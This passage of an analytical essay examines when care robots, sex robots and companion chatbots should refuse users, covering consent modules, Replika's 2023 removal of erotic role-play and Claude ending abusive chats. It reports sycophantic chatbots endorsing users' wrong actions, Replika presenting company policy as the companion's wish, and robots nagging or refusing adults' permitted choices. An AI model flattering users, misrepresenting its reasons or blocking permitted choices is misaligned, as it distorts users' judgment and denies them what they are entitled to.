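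Simply obeying the owner also causes problems. In a 2021 design competition, students programmed a household robot to follow a mother's priorities, so that it would not deliver alcohol while she was out. One judge asked what would happen if the mother was drunk. Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says* (2021) describes a poll of 172 people in which about 60% disliked the assumption that the mother's choices are always good.

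### Refusing twice and then obeying

One respondent to the alcohol poll proposed that the robot should refuse once or twice, with some caring words, and then obey. Human carers do something similar. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings*, interviewed people at a nursing home about a planned robot that would take residents to their therapy sessions. A therapist there said staff always try at least twice to motivate a resident who doesn't want to go. After that, they may say a little more or stop, depending on whether the resident seems wavering.

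This compromise has merit for Emma because it gives her a moment to reconsider and leaves the decision with her. But, as with the tower robot, she would soon learn how many times to ask, and after that the refusals would only delay her. The therapist, who adjusts to the resident's mood, doubted that a robot could recognize such nuances, and a robot that refuses a fixed number of times doesn't try to.

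For Nina, the compromise would be worse than either alternative. If the robot ignores two rude orders and obeys the third, she learns to keep shouting. If she has fallen, ignoring her also delays help she may need urgently.

In a milder version, Marie's robot could offer once to walk to the kitchen with her, mention that walking helps her leg to heal, and fetch the water if she says no. There seems little reason to ask again when an adult has heard and understood the reason. One older participant in the ACCOMPANY groups said that adults have a right not to put up with nagging. In the nursing home study, every group except the residents wanted the robot to try persuasion before it accepted a refusal.

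### Who sets the limits on robots now in use

All the groups in that study agreed that the resident should make the final decision about therapy. A relative said that the robot "should motivate but not decide". They disagreed about safety, because some carers did not want certain residents to walk back to their rooms alone, even if the residents preferred to. Two relatives wanted the robot to show some polite authority, while residents associated respect with being free to decide for themselves. Zhong and Schmiedel spoke to only five residents, and about a robot that was not yet doing the job, so their study is a guide to what people expect.

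The companion robots that older people now have at home mostly give reminders and suggestions. ElliQ, a tabletop robot made by Intuition Robotics, starts conversations, reminds people to take medicine and proposes healthy activities. It is in thousands of American homes, according to the Sealy Center on Aging's *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (2026). The company says that 95% of participants in its programs reported feeling less lonely, but a seller's figure about its own users is weak evidence. In October 2026 the center, part of a university in Texas, was recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with ElliQ for about eight weeks and report what does not fit into their day. ElliQ has no arms, so it cannot refuse to bring someone a drink, but it could still wear them down by suggesting a glass of water too often.

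A more capable robot works in the New Hampshire home of Brian Marquis, who is 59 and has a brain injury and dementia. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes how it rolls into the living room, asks whether he wants to exercise now, and tells him to answer yes or no. It also prompts him to eat lunch and drink water. His wife went looking for a robot, a university laboratory runs this one, and a federal agency helps pay for it, so at least three parties besides Brian have some claim to decide how hard it should push him. His dementia complicates the objection to nagging, because he may not remember that he has already said no.

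Jenkins and Draper's participants tended to trust professionals more than relatives with medical decisions, and some suspected that children who curb a parent's spending are protecting their inheritance. Jenkins and Draper think carers may sometimes limit an older person's autonomy for a while to preserve it for longer. That could justify pressing Marie to walk, since she may otherwise lose the ability. It would justify little in Nina's case, where the robot is protecting her relationships rather than her capacity to choose.

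Another respondent to the alcohol poll suggested that the patient and doctor go through the robot's programming together. For Nina, that would mean asking her before the robot arrived whether she wanted it to correct her manners. If she said yes, she could also decide in advance how to switch that function off.

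## Sex robots that can say no

Nina's care robot refused her in order to improve her manners. In 2017, critics accused an American company, True Companion, of selling a robot whose refusals would make men behave worse, by letting them override a "no". The robot, Roxxxy, was a life-size female figure with several programmed personalities, and the critics objected to one called "Frigid Farrah".

### The Frigid Farrah dispute

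The company's advertising described this character as "reserved and shy" and warned customers that she would probably "not be too appreciative" if they touched her intimately (quoted in Baynes, 2017, *Sex robots with 'resistance setting' let men simulate rape*). Kate Parker, a barrister who runs a charity that teaches pupils about consent, said that this allowed users to simulate rape and that the law should ban it. Norris (2017) argued in *A rape-able sex robot makes the world more dangerous for women* that such a setting conveys to men that violating a woman's refusal is fulfilling.

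True Companion replied that Roxxxy was "simply not programmed to participate in a rape scenario". The company said Frigid Farrah gave her opinion as anyone might on a first date, and would tell a user who moved too quickly that they had just met. It added that Farrah could "help people understand how to be intimate with a partner".

This reply covers what the robot would say, but the critics were worried about what the user could do next. Nothing in the company's statement suggests that the robot could stop him if he carried on. The name also fits poorly with the aim of teaching users to respect a refusal, because "frigid" is an insult for a woman who declines sex.

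It is unclear whether any customer ever owned a Roxxxy with this setting. *Firm unveils X-rated robot* (Chapman, 2010) reported that the inventor, Douglas Hines, presented the robot at a Las Vegas trade fair in January 2010. According to Digital Trends, that model spoke when its sensors detected touch but could not turn its head or move its lips, so it could not have struggled. According to a CNN report from early 2010, reproduced in History of Information's *The World's First Full-Size Robotic Girlfriend*, Hines was taking pre-orders for delivery some months later. The report lists Frigid Farrah among five personalities, although Norris described the setting as new in 2017.

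Baynes and Norris both relied on the company's advertising and statements, and neither quotes an owner. A year later, Reason (2018) wrote that sex robots "don't really exist". The arguments about refusal still mostly concern robots more capable than those people can buy. Mizrak's master's thesis, *The Ethical Design of Sex Robots* (2024), describes a newer model, Harmony, which changes its facial expression when touched and converses through a phone app. A doll owner in *We Were Promised Sex Robots by 2026. Where Are They?* (2026) wants a body and a voice in one machine, but likes nothing on sale because the faces move unnaturally and the bodies aren't mobile.

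### Sparrow's dilemma

The philosopher Robert Sparrow makes the fullest case against such robots in *Robots, rape, and representation* (2017). He accepts that nobody can literally rape a machine that feels nothing, but he is concerned with what an act with a robot represents.

His argument about a robot that can refuse goes as follows:

1. Sex without consent is rape.
2. If a robot shaped like a woman says no and the user carries on, the act represents the rape of a woman.
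3. It is wrong to design a robot so that users can enjoy that representation.
4. Even if the designers have some other purpose, some users will predictably try it, and engineers are responsible for predictable misuse.
5. Designing a realistic female robot that can refuse is therefore morally problematic.

A robot that never refuses avoids this argument but faces another:

1. A realistic female robot that always consents represents a woman who never refuses sex.
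2. The idea that women are always available is central to rape culture, the attitudes that excuse or encourage rape.
3. Designing such a robot is therefore likely to express disrespect for women, and may itself make rape more common.

Sparrow would weigh these objections against possible benefits, such as pleasure for people who cannot find a partner. But he suspects there may be no ethical way to design sex robots modelled on women. He suggests that designers could instead make the robot look so much like a machine that sex with it represents only sex with a robot.

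The argument against the robot that never refuses is the weaker of the two. It depends on people seeing the robot as representing women in general rather than one invented character. A film can include a woman who always wants sex without implying that all women do. Sparrow points out that a film represents her only while someone is watching, whereas the robot does so for as long as it exists. But how long the representation lasts doesn't determine whether it is about all women.

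### What an act with a robot represents

Some robots, like ordinary sex dolls, neither agree nor refuse. Sparrow argues that whether using one represents rape depends on how the community would understand the act, because meaning is social. In his view, the user doesn't decide this, even if he says that he desires the robot as a robot and isn't thinking of women at all.

Sparrow considers two ways to establish what sex with a robot represents. We could ask what most people conclude when they see or hear of the act, or what a fully informed person would conclude by carefully applying the community's concepts. If the robot has said no, both methods imply that the act represents rape. If the robot is silent, they may differ. The careful observer would reason that the robot represents a woman who has not consented. Sparrow suspects that most people in Australia, North America and the UK would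 not think of rape, because they do not infer a lack of consent from silence in other depictions of sex. This is a guess that a survey could test.

Under the careful observer's standard, ordinary use of a doll would be a representation of rape. Sparrow acknowledges that the standard would also cast doubt on any sexual fantasy in which nobody explicitly consents. It could be narrowed by counting silence as refusal only in robots that can say yes. Sparrow rejects this because onlookers cannot inspect a robot's software, and because manufacturers could escape criticism by leaving out the words for consent.

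Mulert (2026) nevertheless adopts a definition of this kind. She calls a sex robot a "rapebot" if it has the technical means to simulate affirmative consent but is designed not to. This definition has the advantage of covering robots that pretend to be asleep or reluctant as well as those that struggle, which matters because many real victims don't struggle. But a maker could escape the label by selling a robot that can't speak. Mulert says such basic models may also be objectionable, and leaves them aside.

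She treats Frigid Farrah as an existing example of simulated reluctance, but notes that few details are available and that it is unclear whether it simulated resistance.

### Effects, messages and character

Sparrow has three different reasons for thinking it wrong to act out rape with a robot, and they need different kinds of support.

The causal argument is that men who act out rape with robots will become more likely to rape women. Sparrow finds it convincing because linking an imagined act with pleasure resembles both conditioning and advertising. But he concedes that decades of research on pornography and violent games have not produced a consensus, and that some people expect robots to reduce rape by providing an outlet. Norris, who condemns the robots, says that research has proved neither that violent pornography causes violence nor that access to the sex industry reduces it. There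 is even less evidence on robots. The medical review that Reason discusses found "no reports of primary data" on how using them affects health. Eskens (2017), in *Is Sex With Robots Rape?*, doubts that researchers will soon know whether substitutes reduce harmful desires, because they lack funding and willing participants.

The expressive argument does not depend on any such effect. Sparrow argues that using the robot expresses contempt for women, and that designing it expresses even more, because design takes a team, money and sustained thought. He says the design would express contempt even if nobody ever used the function. Of his arguments, this one best fits Frigid Farrah, since the advertisement was public whether or not the company ever delivered a robot. Defenders of fantasy reply that enjoying a depiction of something doesn't mean approving of it. Sparrow has some sympathy with that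 reply, but he points out that people condemn racist depictions and sees no good reason to exempt sexist ones.

The third argument is about the user's character. Sparrow draws on virtue ethics, which judges people by their lasting dispositions, including what they enjoy. A man who regularly takes pleasure in simulated rape shows himself to be cruel and sexist, even if he never harms anyone. Sparrow does not think that kindness to a robot counts in a person's favour to the same degree. He says that patting a robot dog does not make someone kind, but leaves open why vice and virtue differ in this way.

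### The consent module

In *Designing Virtuous Sex Robots*, Peeters and Haselager (2019) suggest that if robots can train people in vices, they may also be able to train them in virtues. They propose a consent module, which would let a sex robot discuss what is going to happen and sometimes refuse and end the interaction. They hope this would train compassion, which they define as caring for another person without losing sight of one's own needs.

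The first users of sex robots that can refuse would be people already in therapy for narcissistic personality disorder, a condition marked by a need for admiration and a lack of empathy. Psychiatrists, psychologists and sexologists would help design the robots and supervise their use. The robots would learn their responses from recordings of how compassionate people react to inappropriate behaviour.

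Peeters and Haselager suggest deciding when the robot should refuse by asking whether the user is in meaningful control of what he is doing, and whether complying would reduce that control. In their example, a robot that serves beer could test its owner's breath before fetching another. A sex robot might look for a harsh tone of voice, or for a user who ignores its signs of disinterest. It could then explain its refusal, inform a therapist, or shut down.

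These questions work better for beer than for sex. A man can be sober, polite and in control of himself, and his partner may still say no because she doesn't feel like it. A robot that refused only when it detected a problem with the user would teach him that good behaviour earns a yes. So the module would sometimes have to refuse for no reason he could discover. But if he asks again an hour later and the robot agrees, he learns to keep asking.

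### What evidence the module would need

Peeters and Haselager want clinical trials before any wider use. The evidence they have so far is indirect, and it isn't a good guide to how someone will treat a sexual partner. In one experiment they cite, people who worked with machines that made occasional mistakes became more flexible in solving a group task. In another, people whose robot teammate apologised for its mistakes talked and laughed together more.

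A useful trial would compare the module with the same therapy without a robot, and preferably also with practice conversations led by a human therapist. If the conversations worked just as well, there would be little reason to add the robot. The trial would have to measure how patients treat real partners months later, and ask the partners as well as the patients, because a patient might do well in every session by learning which phrases get the robot to say yes. This matters especially for the group Peeters and Haselager have chosen, because they worry that narcissistic patients could become better manipulators.

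The researchers would also need to record how often patients override the robot's refusals and whether those patients get worse. Peeters and Haselager report that there is little information on successful treatments for the disorder, so the comparison group would be hard to design. Five years later, Mizrak's thesis still called for more data on how people use sex robots.

### When the user ignores the refusal

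Peeters and Haselager admit they have no solution for users who continue after the robot says no. This is a main reason they want to begin under supervision.

Mizrak tries to solve the problem for robots in private homes. He or she agrees with Sparrow that it is unethical to build a robot that refuses and then lets the user continue. Mizrak's "appropriate" consent module would instead shut the robot down, perhaps behind a shield or barrier. The barrier is important because a robot that merely switches off becomes a doll, which Sparrow's careful observer might take to represent an unconscious woman.

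If the barrier worked, this robot would avoid both sides of Sparrow's dilemma, because it would not always be available and nobody could use it to act out rape. But Mizrak fears that a user who learns from the shutdown that force gets him nothing might also conclude that a woman who doesn't stop an attack is allowing it, even though a woman cannot shut herself down as the robot can. Mizrak therefore suggests that the robot could notify human supervisors or therapists, and that violent users could lose the right to use one. The robot would then be reporting on its owner's sexual behaviour. Mizrak accepts this loss of privacy to protect women who might otherwise be harmed, but it is a lot to accept before anyone has shown that the robots cause such harm.

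In ordinary use, Mizrak's robot would express consent in words and body language, set conditions, and keep checking throughout. It would also introduce itself as a robot every time and remind the user of this at random intervals. These disclosures may work against the purpose of the refusal. The training is supposed to succeed because the robot resembles a woman, so that the user's habits carry over to real women, but the disclosures remind him that it is not one. If they stop bad habits from carrying over, they may stop good ones too. Sparrow's machine-like robot has the same limitation. It may not represent the rape of a woman, but it is also unlikely to teach users to listen to women.

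Mizrak concedes that the robot would eventually consent, because hardly anyone would pay for one that refused for a year. Its owner would therefore know that it would say yes sooner or later, much as someone living with the tower robot would learn that it always gives in. Peeters and Haselager expect that a consent module could reduce profits, which gives manufacturers a reason to make refusals rare and brief.

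### Role-play between consenting adults

Some couples agree to act out scenes in which one of them pretends not to consent. Peeters and Haselager observe that Sparrow's account would make this wrong too, and that not everyone will accept that conclusion. They seem right about the implication, because enjoying a representation of rape is wrong under his expressive and character arguments whether the other party is a machine or a willing partner. Sparrow would have to condemn the couples or explain why their case is different.

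Mulert's explanation starts from a defence of *No Mercy*, a video game that simulates rape. After it was banned in Australia, Canada and the UK in 2025, its developers compared playing it to rape role-play between couples at home. Mulert agrees that both simulate rape, but she thinks this is disrespectful to people who have suffered it unless something counteracts the disrespect. In careful role-play, the partners settle their limits beforehand and agree on a safe word that stops the scene at once. Mulert thinks this can cancel the wrong because it affirms the autonomy that the scene pretends to violate. A man alone with a robot cannot do the same, because there is nobody whose autonomy he could affirm.

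Mulert doesn't think it would help to program the robot to negotiate first, because the user would only be simulating respect. One objection is that if simulated rape is real disrespect, simulated negotiation should be real respect. Mulert replies that a person can express disrespect alone, but that respect requires someone else to recognise. She says that burning an LGBTQ+ flag alone in one's room is disrespectful, but raising one there does not confer respect in the same way. This isn't entirely convincing, because someone who declines to read an absent friend's diary surely respects her, even if the friend never finds out.

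Mulert's objection to a man alone with his robot doesn't settle whether a clinic could use one in a supervised consent module. She allows that a therapist may play a patient's abuser through a deepfake, a realistic computer-generated likeness, because the setting serves the patient's recovery. Peeters and Haselager's proposed module also includes a real therapist and is meant to teach respect for consent.

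### Whether a machine can consent

Eskens argues that a consent module in a robot of the near future could only act out consent. For consent to be valid, a person must understand the relevant facts, agree without undue pressure, and be able to weigh the consequences. A robot programmed to say yes or no does none of this, so neither answer has moral force. A writer interviewed in WPSU's *What's New in the World of Robot Sex* (2017) made a similar point about Frigid Farrah. She said that headlines about "raping" robots implied that consent is a matter of behaviour rather than understanding and desire.

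This creates a puzzle. Children, unconscious people and animals can't consent either, which is why sex with them is wrong. Eskens asks why the same isn't true of robots, and rejects three answers before accepting a fourth:

- Robots are artificial. But if that were the reason, a person's consent would matter less with every artificial body part.
- Robots cannot suffer harm. But assaulting an unconscious person who never finds out is still seriously wrong.
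- Robots are much further from being able to consent. But consent is either valid or not, and coming closer to the threshold makes no difference.
- Robots have no moral status. People and animals matter for their own sake because they can feel, and some are also self-aware. Robots that neither feel nor have self-awareness do not matter in this way, so nobody needs their consent.

Eskens's conclusion removes one objection to sex robots but, as Eskens acknowledges, does not answer Sparrow, whose concern is for women. The conclusion also means that a user has no duty to the robot to accept its refusal. Any reason he has to accept it must come from what ignoring the refusal would express, or from how ignoring it might affect him and the people he meets.

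In *Robot sex and consent*, Frank and Nyholm (2017) look further ahead, to a time when the law might treat robots as "electronic persons". They ask whether it is conceivable, possible and desirable for a humanoid robot to be able to consent to sex, and consider reasons for answering yes and no to each question. They also examine how consent relates to free will and consciousness, and whether consent is an adequate standard for sexual ethics.

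A consenting robot is at least conceivable under Eskens's conditions, which require it to understand what it is agreeing to, agree freely and weigh the consequences. It is much less certain that anyone could build one, and Sparrow doubts that people will ever know how to make a machine that feels.

It is hard to see who would buy such a robot, since one that could truly consent could also refuse its buyer permanently. Eskens adds that if robots came to feel, making and selling them for sex might become seriously wrong. Sparrow thinks that a sentient robot might not care about sex, in which case forcing it might be no worse than stealing from it. But if its makers had designed it to care, it might suffer as a person would. Both are considering robots that definitely feel, but companies may have to decide without knowing whether their products do. Anthropic did this in 2025 when it let its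 chatbot Claude end some abusive conversations, partly in case Claude had interests of its own.

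## Chatbot companions that began to refuse: Replika in 2023 and Claude in 2025

Few people have owned a sex robot that could refuse them, but chatbot partners were already common in February 2023, when many Replika users found that theirs no longer responded to sexual advances. Luka, the American company that makes Replika, had sold sexual conversation to subscribers as a feature called erotic role-play. Roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024).

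### Italy's order and Luka's response

The trouble began when an order from Italy's data protection authority, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), required Luka to immediately stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. The authority's main concern was children. Journalists who tested the app had reported that it gave minors sexually inappropriate replies. New users had to supply only a name, an email address and a gender, and the app did not block people who said outright that they were underage. The authority also noted that Luka advertised Replika as a way to improve mood and calm anxiety, which it thought could increase the risk to emotionally fragile people. It also objected that the privacy policy did not explain how Luka used children's data.

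Luka blocked Italian users completely, as the order required, but it also removed erotic role-play for the rest of the world. The order did not require Luka to stop adults from having sexual conversations with a chatbot, in Italy or anywhere else, though De Freitas and colleagues describe the removal as a response to it. Luka may have feared that other regulators would follow, but users had to guess why the change had happened and how long it would last.

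A companion that had previously engaged in sexual roleplay now answered, "let's change the subject". On Reddit, users wrote of "sexual rejection" and "heartbreak", and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, Luka allowed people who had signed up before 1 February to restore their original companion. New users did not get sexual roleplay.

Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) records that the authority suspended its order in June 2023 on six conditions. Luka had to show Italians an updated privacy policy before they signed up, ask for their age on every registration page, and stop minors from getting in by entering a second, false date of birth. It also had to make it easy for people to exercise their data rights, and submit plans for keeping out under-18s and for letting users report inappropriate replies. Again,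 none of these conditions forbade sexual conversations with adults. Luka offered to drop them in Italy, where it promised a free version and a paid one with romantic but not sexual content. Whether a Replika would have sexual conversations with an adult therefore came to depend on where the user lived and when they had joined.

In April 2025 the authority, Garante privacy, fined Luka €5 million. It found that, until the day of the original order, Luka had not identified a legal basis for using people's data, had published an inadequate privacy policy and had not checked users' ages. *Administrative fine of 5 million euros*, a summary by datepersonale.md, adds that Luka's newer age check still had flaws. The authority also opened a new inquiry into how Luka had trained its model. An appeal against the fine was pending when the authority published its decision. The fine was for mishandling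 data and did not help users whose companions had changed overnight.

### How users reacted

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. Users wrote about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day before the change, and 141 negative and 60 positive afterwards. The share of negative posts stayed unusually high for nearly a month. No such shift occurred in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the reaction was not just seasonal or the usual complaints about updates.

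Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 before the change to 63 after it, or from 0.13% of all posts to 0.65%. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites this fivefold rise in share as part of the causal evidence that altering an app can harm users. But De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that comparing posts before and after cannot establish a cause. The numbers are also small, and people who are upset have more reason to post. Posts containing the word "refund" rose far more, from 3 to 321.

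The researchers also read 100 of the posts their software had classed as sad, to check whether the sadness was grief. Of these, 65 expressed sadness explicitly and 40 attributed it to the total loss of the user's Replika. In a separate survey, 120 Replika users imagined losing various things for good. They expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app, car or game character, but less than a pet (64 against 75 on a 100-point scale). But they did not expect to be clearly more disappointed by losing Replika than by losing the app or the car. This supports the researchers' view that mourning differs from a customer's disappointment. However, the survey went out through Replika's official channels, where the most devoted users are likely to gather.

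### Was it the refusal or the change?

Users lost a companion they knew just as it began to refuse them, so the effects of the loss and the refusals are hard to separate. Free users, who had never had access to erotic role-play, also complained that their Replika's personality had changed, which suggests that the refusals were not the only reason people were upset.

Two experiments provide a little more evidence. In the first, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Those who read that their companion had turned cold and rejected their attempts to hang out scored 51 out of 100 for mourning, compared with 8 for those who read that nothing had changed. When the company also offered to restore the original companion, mourning after the cold update fell to 39. The same offer raised mourning to 16 when nothing had changed, perhaps because people suspected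 a hidden difference. This experiment doesn't separate the effect of change from that of rejection. The second tested change without rejection by telling some of 302 users that their companion had become more capable and could now be in love with more than 600 other people at once. They scored 40 for mourning, compared with 14 for users whose companion had stayed the same.

People have also grieved when a real update took away a familiar chatbot without introducing a new refusal. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users had grown fond of, with GPT-5. Lai (2026) studied the protest that followed in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* reports that Lai analysed 1,482 posts and found users mourning the model as people mourn a dead friend. According to *LLM Spirals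 of Delusion* (2026), users complained that GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport and could not follow the private language they had developed with GPT-4o.

Refusal may still have made users' distress worse. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, reports that Replika's change provoked more sadness, more signs of poor mental health and more talk of total loss than ChatGPT's switch to GPT-5. But Replika's users may simply have had more to lose, because unlike most ChatGPT users, they had chosen a product sold as a companion.

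Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison so far in *Disrupted Companionship*. They compiled 30 cases in which a company altered or ended people's companions, and analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments for 19 of them. In the average case, the odds that a post expressed anxiety immediately rose by 10%. Changes that took away something users relied on to keep up the relationship raised the odds of suicidal expression by 46% relative to changes that did not. This result describes what communities wrote, not how many people were suicidal. The study also groups new limits on what a companion will say with complete shutdowns, so it cannot isolate the effect of refusal.

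People who joined Replika after 1 February 2023 would be a better test of whether refusal itself caused the grief, because their companions refused sex from the beginning. If it did, they should have suffered as well. If they were merely annoyed, or didn't care, the harm came from breaking up an established relationship. The existing evidence favours the second explanation. It also suggests that the wording mattered, since "let's change the subject" sounds like a partner who has lost interest. The imagined companion that turned cold was painful for the same reason.

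### Claude leaves abusive conversations

Anthropic introduced a different kind of refusal in August 2025, when it let two of its models end conversations with persistently harmful or abusive users of its consumer chat service (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, 2025). The company said the feature came mainly from its work on AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that people ought to respect. Anthropic was highly uncertain whether Claude had any moral status, but wanted to take easy precautions in case it did.

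Anthropic's evidence came from testing Claude Opus 4 before its release. The model strongly preferred to avoid harmful tasks, such as producing sexual content involving minors or helping with large-scale violence. It showed what Anthropic called "apparent distress" when real users asked for harmful content. In simulations, it tended to end such conversations when given the option.

Claude may end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect it have failed, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic instructs it not to do so if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. A user whose chat has ended can immediately start another, or edit earlier messages and continue from that point. Anthropic added the editing option so that people would not lose important long conversations. This matters to anyone who uses Claude as a companion, because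 much of the relationship may be in a single long chat.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse these requests, so Claude would be expected to show an aversion to them whether or not it feels anything. The tests are therefore weak evidence of feeling. The aversion could still matter, since people's aversions also have causes, and their dislike of being hit is real even though evolution produced it. But there are good independent grounds for believing that people suffer, which is not the case for Claude.

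It is also unclear whether ending a chat would help. An abusive user can open a new one, and Claude must again try several times to redirect them before it may leave. If processing abuse is bad for Claude, a determined user could inflict as much of it as before. Perhaps most people give up when a conversation closes, but Anthropic's announcement gives no figures.

A third worry is that people who hear that a chatbot may leave because it is distressed could conclude that it has feelings, much as participants in Yun and colleagues' study took their companion's refusals for personal boundaries. The feature is at least less manipulative than the sobbing tower robot. Claude ends the conversation without begging the user to be kind, more like the robot that moved away from children in the shopping mall. Anthropic also told the public that it did not know whether there was any welfare to protect.

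The exception for people at risk puts a person's safety ahead of a machine's possible welfare. But someone in a crisis may be abusive, and Claude could misread that person, just as Nina's robot might misread an urgent request. Like the robot, Claude should keep helping when in doubt.

The best argument for the feature is that it has almost no downside. Anthropic expected that the vast majority of users would never notice it. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports that a journalist tried to provoke Claude into ending a conversation and failed. When a precaution has so little downside, even a small chance that it prevents suffering may justify it. The same reasoning would not support a refusal that took away something users depend on, as Replika's did. Anthropic could let Claude leave without deciding whether a machine can consent to anything.

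### The harm of never refusing

Research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI to agree with users too readily or flatter them, suggests that a companion that always goes along with people is not kinder than one that sometimes refuses, even if refusals can hurt them. A sycophantic chatbot may still decline a dangerous request, but it fails to withhold its approval.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 language models thousands of personal questions and descriptions of things people had done or planned to do. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than human respondents did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of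 the time. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and others in the study, so these rates may not hold today.

The experiments on people should go out of date more slowly. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed their actions or told them they were at fault. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. All participants then rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising.

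| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, sycophantic against non-sycophantic AI | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying how human the reply sounded | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

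The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, but a single conversation still produced them. An earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), suggests one reason: the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or how that person might see things.

These figures come from comparing a chatbot that took the user's side with one that did not. Every participant received advice, so some of the gap may come from the second chatbot making people more contrite rather than the first making them stubborn. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers also measured what people said they were willing to do, not whether they did it.

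Even so, participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, rated its answers higher and were more inclined to use it again. A company that gives users what they like will therefore tend to make its chatbot more sycophantic.

Later work suggests that the effects build up. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), participants used a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks. By the end, they were nearly as likely to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social lives. Most people who could choose between styles of reply preferred the sycophantic one. It made them feel understood, though they didn't think its advice was better.

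Telling people what they are talking to does not seem to fix this. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, it made no difference whether participants believed the reply came from a person or an AI. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested labels on 2,610 people who discussed real conflicts with a chatbot. A label saying "This chatbot is AI" had no detectable effect. A label warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it less, but did not reliably make them less sure of themselves or more willing to make up with the other person. So the man who wants to stop his medicine needs a companion that will disagree with him, and a label on an agreeable one is a poor substitute.

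### Who decided, and for whom

Luka's refusal was supposed to protect children, and it probably protected Luka too. Those who lost out were mostly adult subscribers, who had done nothing wrong and got nothing in return. An Italian regulator's order prompted the change, but Luka went beyond the order by applying it worldwide. The change was unnecessary in Italy, where users were already shut out.

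Anthropic also didn't consult users before letting Claude end conversations. But the users affected bring it on themselves by persisting after several refusals, and they lose only one conversation, which they can reopen from an earlier point. The decision was meant to benefit Claude, which may have no interests. If it has none, the mistake does little harm.

A companion that declines to endorse its user's side of a quarrel helps both the user and the friend or partner they are quarrelling with. But users tend to prefer being told they are right, so this refusal is the easiest to defend by its results and the hardest to justify to the customer. An operator who imposes it is being somewhat paternalistic. Still, users can ignore a mild disagreement, whereas Luka's users could not ignore Replika's refusals.

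### Notice, a reason and an appeal

Operators have few legal duties to explain such changes. *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans*, a legal review, finds that the law barely regulates a companion as long as the company discloses that it is artificial and the product performs as promoted. A later US complaint about Replika's marketing concerned other matters. Operators' obligations to their users are therefore still largely moral.

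One argument for notice is that companies that invite people to form these attachments, and earn money from them, should not end them without warning when a warning would be easy to give. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when they knew beforehand that a chatbot would disappear, especially if they were strongly attached to it. But in their own data, poor communication made no clear difference to distress at the time of a change, though signs of depression grew faster over the following two weeks. Practical help, such as a way to export old conversations or keep using an earlier model, had a clearer link with how people coped. When a company offered none, the odds of expressing loneliness rose by 49% relative to cases where it did. These estimates are rough because they are based on only 19 cases.

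Some changes cannot wait. A company that learns its chatbot is sending sexual messages to children should stop them immediately, without a week's notice. But Luka had a narrower option. Only subscribers could use erotic role-play, and they had given payment details, which Luka later recommended to the Italian authority as an additional check on age. Luka could have shut out everyone else at once and given subscribers notice. Payment details don't prove age, since a teenager can borrow a card, but they would have let Luka separate the urgent part of the problem from the rest.

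Giving a reason is easier than giving notice, so leaving it out is harder to excuse. Even in an emergency, Replika could have told users that Luka had switched off sexual conversations for everyone. "Let's change the subject" was unkind, and it was also misleading because it presented a company's policy as a partner's wish. Users who heard the true reason would have known that they hadn't caused the change, and could have directed their anger at the company. Some would have disliked the reminder that a company runs their companion, but they were about to find that out anyway, in a worse way. An honest explanation is justified even though no one has yet shown that it reduces users' grief.

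An appeal makes the most sense when a refusal depends on a fact about one person. Luka told the Italian authority that it would check conversations for signs that a user was a minor. Software that does this will sometimes flag an adult, who ought to be able to prove their age and get their companion back. Someone who loses access to an account for abuse they didn't commit ought to be able to appeal too. Claude's users hardly need an appeal, because they can start a new chat.

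When a new limit applies to everybody, there is no individual mistake to correct. Subscribers who paid for a feature that has been removed should get a refund, as they would for any other product. The operator should also let users return to the earlier version if it can do so safely, since this reduced but did not eliminate mourning in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. Luka eventually did this, but only for people who had joined by a certain date and only after weeks of protest, and rewarding protest favours the users who complain the most.

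Popularity also cannot settle which limits stay. Many of those who protested GPT-4o's removal wanted back a model that Cheng and colleagues had found sycophantic, and people generally prefer sycophantic answers. An operator should listen to such complaints but may have good reason to reject them. OpenAI gave in at first and restored GPT-4o as an option for paying customers within days. It later scheduled the final shutdown for 13 February 2026, and this time users knew the date in advance.

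## The Paro robot seal and the charge of deception

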